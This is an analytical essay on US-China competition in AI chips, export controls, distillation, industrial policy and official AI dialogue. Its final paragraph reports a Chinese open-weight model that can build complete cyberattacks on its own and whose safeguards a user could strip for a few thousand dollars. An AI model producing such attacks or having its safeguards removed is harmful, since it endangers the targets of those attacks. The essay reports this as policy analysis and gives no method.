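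These figures compare only theoretical peak performance. The gap in performance per dollar is smaller. Assuming that Huawei's newest chip costs about $20,000, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia offers about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar, and that the two may be level on memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. But in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

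*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate uses satellite images of the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use, and sales data to infer which chips are inside. Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. This comparison does not measure the two countries' total capacity, since Horinger is one site among many and two others in China may be slightly larger. But it weakens the part of Wang and Kroeber's explanation that says cheap electricity helps make up for worse chips, because Horinger has access to plenty of power and Huawei still lacks enough good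 chips to make full use of it.

### Sales, smuggling and rented chips

The hawks blame many of the disappointing results on leaks in the controls, and there is good evidence for this. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one in a data center in Malaysia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports estimates of this rented capacity of about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's entire output for the year.

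Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November drew attention to the problem. He stepped down after revelations about an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. Associated Press described her as a suspected Chinese government agent but said it could not independently confirm the media reports (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). Elon Musk and David Sacks, who have both advised Trump on technology, cast doubt on the spy story, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026).

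The reports about enforcement matter more for the policy. According to Rhodium, they alleged that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it, and stalled for months on blacklisting the company. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November. *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Nvidia also set up a committee to oversee its export compliance.

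In the same month, the administration introduced a rule requiring a license for advanced chips in data centers that rent "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now also need licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but its export control bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026).

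The rule took effect on 19 November, four years after the first broad chip controls. Hawks can say that Washington has never properly tried its policy. Kroeber's side can answer that a policy should be judged with its usual loopholes included, since companies will always have strong reasons to find new ones and to lobby against closing them.

Washington deliberately loosened its controls by licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make on its own in a year until at least 2028. But that assumed Beijing would let its companies buy them. When China turned away the weaker H20 in 2025, McGuire called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic." Beijing kept restricting American chips even after Washington offered the much stronger H200, which suggests that it does want self-reliance, as Kroeber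 says, though it may also be holding out for something better.

Huang argued that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology, but Beijing's import limits can prevent that dependence. The limits also give Chinese chipmakers a protected market even without an American ban, so the US controls may be less responsible for the chipmakers' progress than Wang and Kroeber suggest.

### How far Chinese models trail

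In August 2025, Wang and Kroeber wrote that Chinese language models were "at most, six months behind American leaders" and that the gap was steadily shrinking. By late 2026 it seemed to be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post, describes the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine. These figures are rough, and nine months is still a short lag for an industry whose main chipmaker produces one twenty-sixth of Nvidia's compute, but the essay's prediction of a shrinking gap has not held up.

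Distillation makes the lag hard to interpret. A developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model costs far less because it benefits from some of the compute and research that the stronger model's owner paid for. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of the method.

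To the extent that Chinese developers relied on distillation, a six-month lag partly reflected how quickly they could learn from American models, and they might not have kept that pace alone. This supports the hawks' claim that China is weaker than its models suggest. Reuters points out that distillation could also undercut the chip controls, because a Chinese company can benefit from American compute without owning or renting American chips.

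Parekh notes that in November Washington and the American labs acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to the chip rules.

### Kroeber's view of AI and the question of timing

Kroeber, who says he is not an expert in AI, reasons from earlier technologies. He told Patel that language models are "just the substrate" for the applications built on them. He also draws on Amar Bhidé's book *The Venturesome Economy*, which stresses that innovation depends heavily on demanding customers as well as inventive producers. He therefore thinks the United States has "a fairly strong edge," because American companies can learn from users in most of the world while Chinese firms work inside what he called a "walled garden."

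Patel suggested that China's scarce compute would be spread too thinly among Huawei, ByteDance, Alibaba and others. Kroeber called this "a fair point" and said that Beijing could not force them all to pool their chips, but he thought the constraint would disappear if China solved its chip problem quickly. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are likely to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

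Chips are just as important given his emphasis on applications, because a popular application needs a lot of compute to serve its users. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owns and operates a large AI data center outside China, and he blames the shortage of chips. That shortage may help keep Chinese firms inside the walled garden.

How much a delay matters depends on timing, which Rhodium discusses in terms of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In its full form, models would design their successors without human help, which Rhodium says is not yet possible but may be near. A three-year delay could decide the contest if full self-improvement arrives within that time and lets the leader widen its lead. If AI instead spreads through the economy over 30 years, as Kroeber's comparison with the internet implies, China would still get most of the benefits,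 only slightly later.

Some hawks also make a safety argument. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and others believe that self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing American development, but that the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too.

Rhodium also estimated how American policy would affect compute. Its ratios are smaller than the 26 to 1 above because they compare the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including rented chips. In one scenario, Trump makes deals that let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces its controls and withdraws the H200 licenses, and the gap doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027. The results for 2030 depend heavily on China's own chip production:

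| US compute as a multiple of China's, 2030 | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals and rented compute | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls make a large difference if Chinese chipmaking stumbles but a small one if it succeeds. Wang and Kroeber would add that strict controls themselves push China to expand production faster. If that effect were strong enough to move China from slow to fast growth, the United States would have a fivefold lead under either policy. The evidence on memory and chipmaking tools makes such rapid expansion look unlikely by 2030, but it is less reassuring about the following decade. Rhodium expects Washington to waver between the two policies while Beijing keeps working toward self-reliance.

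## Chinese investment, American rebuilding and official contact as an alternative

Kroeber told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would rather see Chinese companies build factories in the United States under strict rules, and that he wants American and Chinese officials to talk far more than they do. He and Wang set out the domestic part of his alternative, a program of public investment and reform, in their essay.

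### Chinese factories in the United States

Kroeber thinks the United States will not revive the industries where it has fallen behind unless it invites the world's leading companies to come and compete. He means electric vehicles, green energy and industrial automation. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that China was "an industrial basket case" 45 years ago and learned from the foreign companies it let in.

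His main example is Tesla. When joint ventures with foreign companies failed to produce strong Chinese carmakers, Beijing bet on electric cars, and Kroeber cites estimates that it spent $200 billion to $300 billion subsidizing them and their suppliers. By 2018 companies such as BYD were good at batteries and software, he says, but bad at designing cars that people wanted. That year Tesla became the first foreign carmaker that the government allowed to build a factory without a Chinese partner. The cars it made in Shanghai from 2019 became status symbols. Chinese companies saw what their own cars lacked and hired German designers, and by about 2022 they could match Tesla on price and quality.

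Tesla probably sped up a change that had already begun, since BYD had hired Wolfgang Egger, a former head of design at Audi, by 2017. Tesla may have helped China as much through its suppliers. The company has said that its Shanghai plant buys more than 95 percent of its parts in China.

It is also unclear whether Chinese investment would help American carmakers as much as Tesla helped Chinese ones. Chinese carmakers already had the batteries and the supply chain, and Tesla showed them how to make a more polished car. American carmakers lack cheap batteries and their suppliers, which take longer to acquire than better styling. If a BYD plant in Ohio imported its cells and machinery from China, its workers would mostly learn to assemble cars, which Americans already know how to do.

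A joint plant that Toyota and General Motors opened in Fremont, California, in 1984 may be a better precedent, though Kroeber did not mention it. The plant used a factory that GM had closed and rehired many of its workers. James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos reported in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) that it needed 19 hours of labor per car, compared with 31 at a GM plant in Massachusetts and 16 at a Toyota plant in Japan. American workers evidently could learn process knowledge from a foreign company quite quickly, though GM took much longer to apply the lessons elsewhere. But Japan was a military ally, and the US government did not have to worry about what Toyota might report to the Japanese government.

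Kroeber shares the hawks' concerns about factory data and dual-use technology. He proposes regulating Chinese investors as closely as China regulates foreign ones, for example by requiring them to keep their data in the United States. US policy on cars is much stricter. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bars Chinese-owned carmakers from selling new internet-connected cars in the United States from the 2027 model year, even if they build them there. Trump has said he would welcome Chinese carmakers that build plants and hire Americans, but the rule would have to change first.

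Kroeber's rules would do less to address a third objection, that subsidized Chinese companies could drive American ones out of business. A US study reported in *China’s 5-year plans significantly impact American factories* (Ma, 2026) found job cuts and lower investment at American plants in the industries Beijing targets. A Chinese company that built a factory in Ohio would hire people there, but it could still use profits or cheap credit from home to undercut its American rivals. If they closed, the United States would have factories but no companies of its own that knew how to design the products.

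Beijing may not want the deal either. Kroeber expects it to be very reluctant to let its technology "high fliers" set up in the United States, where their know-how might leak, and thinks that even basic terms would take one to three years to negotiate. In July 2025, after the interview, China began requiring export licenses for some technology used to make battery materials, which supports his view.

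Licensing can avoid some of these problems. Ford owns a battery plant in Marshall, Michigan, that uses technology licensed from the Chinese battery company CATL. Ford employs the workers and controls the site, so it has more say over the data and more chance to learn. Some Republicans in Congress attacked the arrangement anyway, which suggests that strict rules on ownership and data would not satisfy every critic.

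### The boards of trade and investment

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to create a board of trade and a board of investment, which could in principle negotiate the kind of terms Kroeber wants. Progress has been slow. In July officials were still discussing the trade board's structure and functions, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on board of trade arrangements* (2026), and the board first met on 13 November, by video. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed farm trade and a September plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. For about 90 percent of the products covered, tariffs would fall to the rates each country charges most trading partners. The cuts would be worthwhile, but $30 billion is only about a tenth of what the United States bought from China in 2025.

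A working group on agriculture met in Beijing ten days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first agricultural working group meeting under Board of Trade* (2026). Trump told Xi that month that the board had brought more balance to the relationship, as EconoTimes' *Trump Says U.S.-China Board of Trade Has Brought Greater Balance* (2026) reports. The investment board matters more for Kroeber's proposal, but much less information about it is available. In September, negotiators discussed setting it up, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but the Chinese accounts of the November meetings do not mention it.

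### Chinese AI models in American companies

Congress is now having much the same argument about software. Many Chinese AI developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the parameters so that anyone can download, modify and run the model. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China issued a joint report on American companies that use these models. The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen say that state support lets Chinese developers charge prices that American developers struggle to match, and they expect the terms to worsen once customers depend on the models.

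Airbnb told the committees that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including one in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company has paid the models' developers. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

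The data objection is therefore weaker here than it would be for a Chinese-run factory. The Huawei comparison is also imperfect because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using that copy whatever Beijing decides, though it might not get the next version. The committees make a stronger case when they warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, and that modified copies are hard to trace once they are built into other products.

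The report also fits poorly with Kroeber's picture of Chinese AI companies working inside a "walled garden," since their models have spread through American business. It fits better with his view of where the money goes, because Airbnb and DoorDash get a useful product without paying the Chinese developers.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight program to compete with Chinese models and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

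### Rebuilding American industry

Wang and Kroeber want the United States to put most of its effort into competing. In *The Real China Model*, they make electricity the top priority and call for more nuclear, gas and renewable power, more battery storage and new high-voltage lines. Electricity supplies 22 percent of the energy used in the United States and nearly 30 percent in China, where the share is growing about ten times as fast. They also want faster construction permits, generous federal funding for basic research, liberal immigration rules and an end to Trump's tariffs.

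They expect big infrastructure projects to create demand for new technology and give workers practice in building it. Immigration matters because people abroad now have much of the process knowledge the United States needs. The politics of immigration are difficult. In September 2025, a few weeks after the essay appeared, immigration agents detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Many had come to install and test the equipment.

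Wang and Kroeber blame earlier failures on missing infrastructure and slow procedures. They write that Biden's plan to bring internet service to almost every American had connected nobody by the time he left office, and that barriers to building power lines made it hard for energy companies to use his tax credits for wind and solar. They also want the US government to tolerate more failure. Kroeber complained to Patel that the government made one loan to Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt, and everyone concluded that industrial policy does not work. The Energy Department actually made many loans, including $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it early. This strengthens Kroeber's point, because Solyndra's failure has overshadowed Tesla's success, which was worth much more.

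Wu Jieh-min (2026), a Taiwanese sociologist at Academia Sinica, replied in *Foreign Affairs* with *The Dark Side of China's Success*. He argues that Wang and Kroeber describe China's results but leave out the political system that produced them. He writes that China treated migrant workers as unequal citizens and extracted the value they created, so its process knowledge "came at an enormous social cost." He thinks the United States could not achieve the same results without similar coercion, and that permitting rules can protect people from the state. He would have the United States rely on its capital markets and its allies' factories.

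Wu is right about the harm to workers. Under China's household registration system, millions of rural people who moved to the cities to work in factories had limited access to schools and health care there. But he overstates what Wang and Kroeber propose. They say Washington should not copy Beijing's "massive and often wasteful investments," and nothing in their program requires holding down wages or consumption. Germany and Japan, both democracies for decades, have plenty of process knowledge. Wu's point about permits is harder to answer, because the essay does not say which reviews to cut or who would lose the power to object.

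Hawks can reply that the United States can rebuild while keeping its controls. Biden tried to do both in 2022. He signed the CHIPS Act, which included $39 billion in grants for chip factories, and two months later restricted chip sales to China. The two policies barely compete for money, since the bureau that runs export controls had a budget of about $190 million in 2024. Controls cost American chip companies some sales, and therefore some research money, but Wang and Kroeber do not show that this loss outweighs the lead that the controls protect. Their argument is much stronger against tariffs, which raise American factories' costs.

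### Contact between officials

Kroeber told Patel that Trump inherited about 100 working-level dialogues with the Chinese government in 2017 and got rid of all of them, leaving only trade talks. This is roughly right but too simple, because Trump and Xi set up four new high-level dialogues that April, on security, the economy, law enforcement and social issues, which soon lapsed. Kroeber also criticizes Biden, who he says waited two years to reopen channels and then did so sparingly.

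Kroeber thinks the lack of official contact had terrible consequences in the first weeks of COVID. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, staff from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) worked inside its Chinese counterpart. By the time COVID appeared, he said, the United States "literally had no way of understanding what was going on." Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC had cut its staff in China from about 47 to about 14 since Trump took office, and that an American adviser to the Chinese agency had left in July 2019. But some contact remained, and the heads of the two agencies spoke by phone in early January 2020. An adviser in Beijing might have picked up a warning sooner, but officials in Wuhan were withholding information from their own superiors, and nobody can say how many lives an earlier warning would have saved.

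Skeptics say that the old dialogues produced little besides meetings. In its 2020 strategy on China, the Trump White House saw no value in engagement for the sake of symbolism and demanded tangible results. Skeptics can point to September 2015, when dialogues were plentiful and Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, where it later put missiles. Official channels also don't help if one side won't use them. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023.

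These cases show that talks rarely change what Beijing wants, but Kroeber claims only that they reduce ignorance and surprise. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council and is not a dove, takes a similar view. He doubts that the two countries can resolve their basic disagreements, but ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* quotes him as saying that better communication about specific issues can provide "tactical reassurance."

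On AI, Patel suggested something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Kroeber liked the aim but thought the model was a poor fit. He said the hotline worked because a few people on each side controlled the nuclear weapons, whereas AI is spread across many companies and users, and nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. He wanted a much wider network of contacts but was "kind of pessimistic" about getting one soon.

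The governments have since moved faster than he expected. American and Chinese officials had met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing shared risks (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*), and the two sides held an AI dialogue as part of that month's trade talks. After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue, with another round due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence." ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on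 military crisis communications.

Much of this is still a plan. Bessent said in November that the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, the Russian news agency Sputnik reported. But as of 17 November, the next round of talks had not taken place, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular conversation before an emergency, which is close to what Kroeber wanted.

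The House report gives a good example of why he doubted a hotline would be enough. It describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and whose safeguards a user could remove for a few thousand dollars. If someone in a third country removed them to launch an attack, the US and Chinese governments might not know until it had begun.
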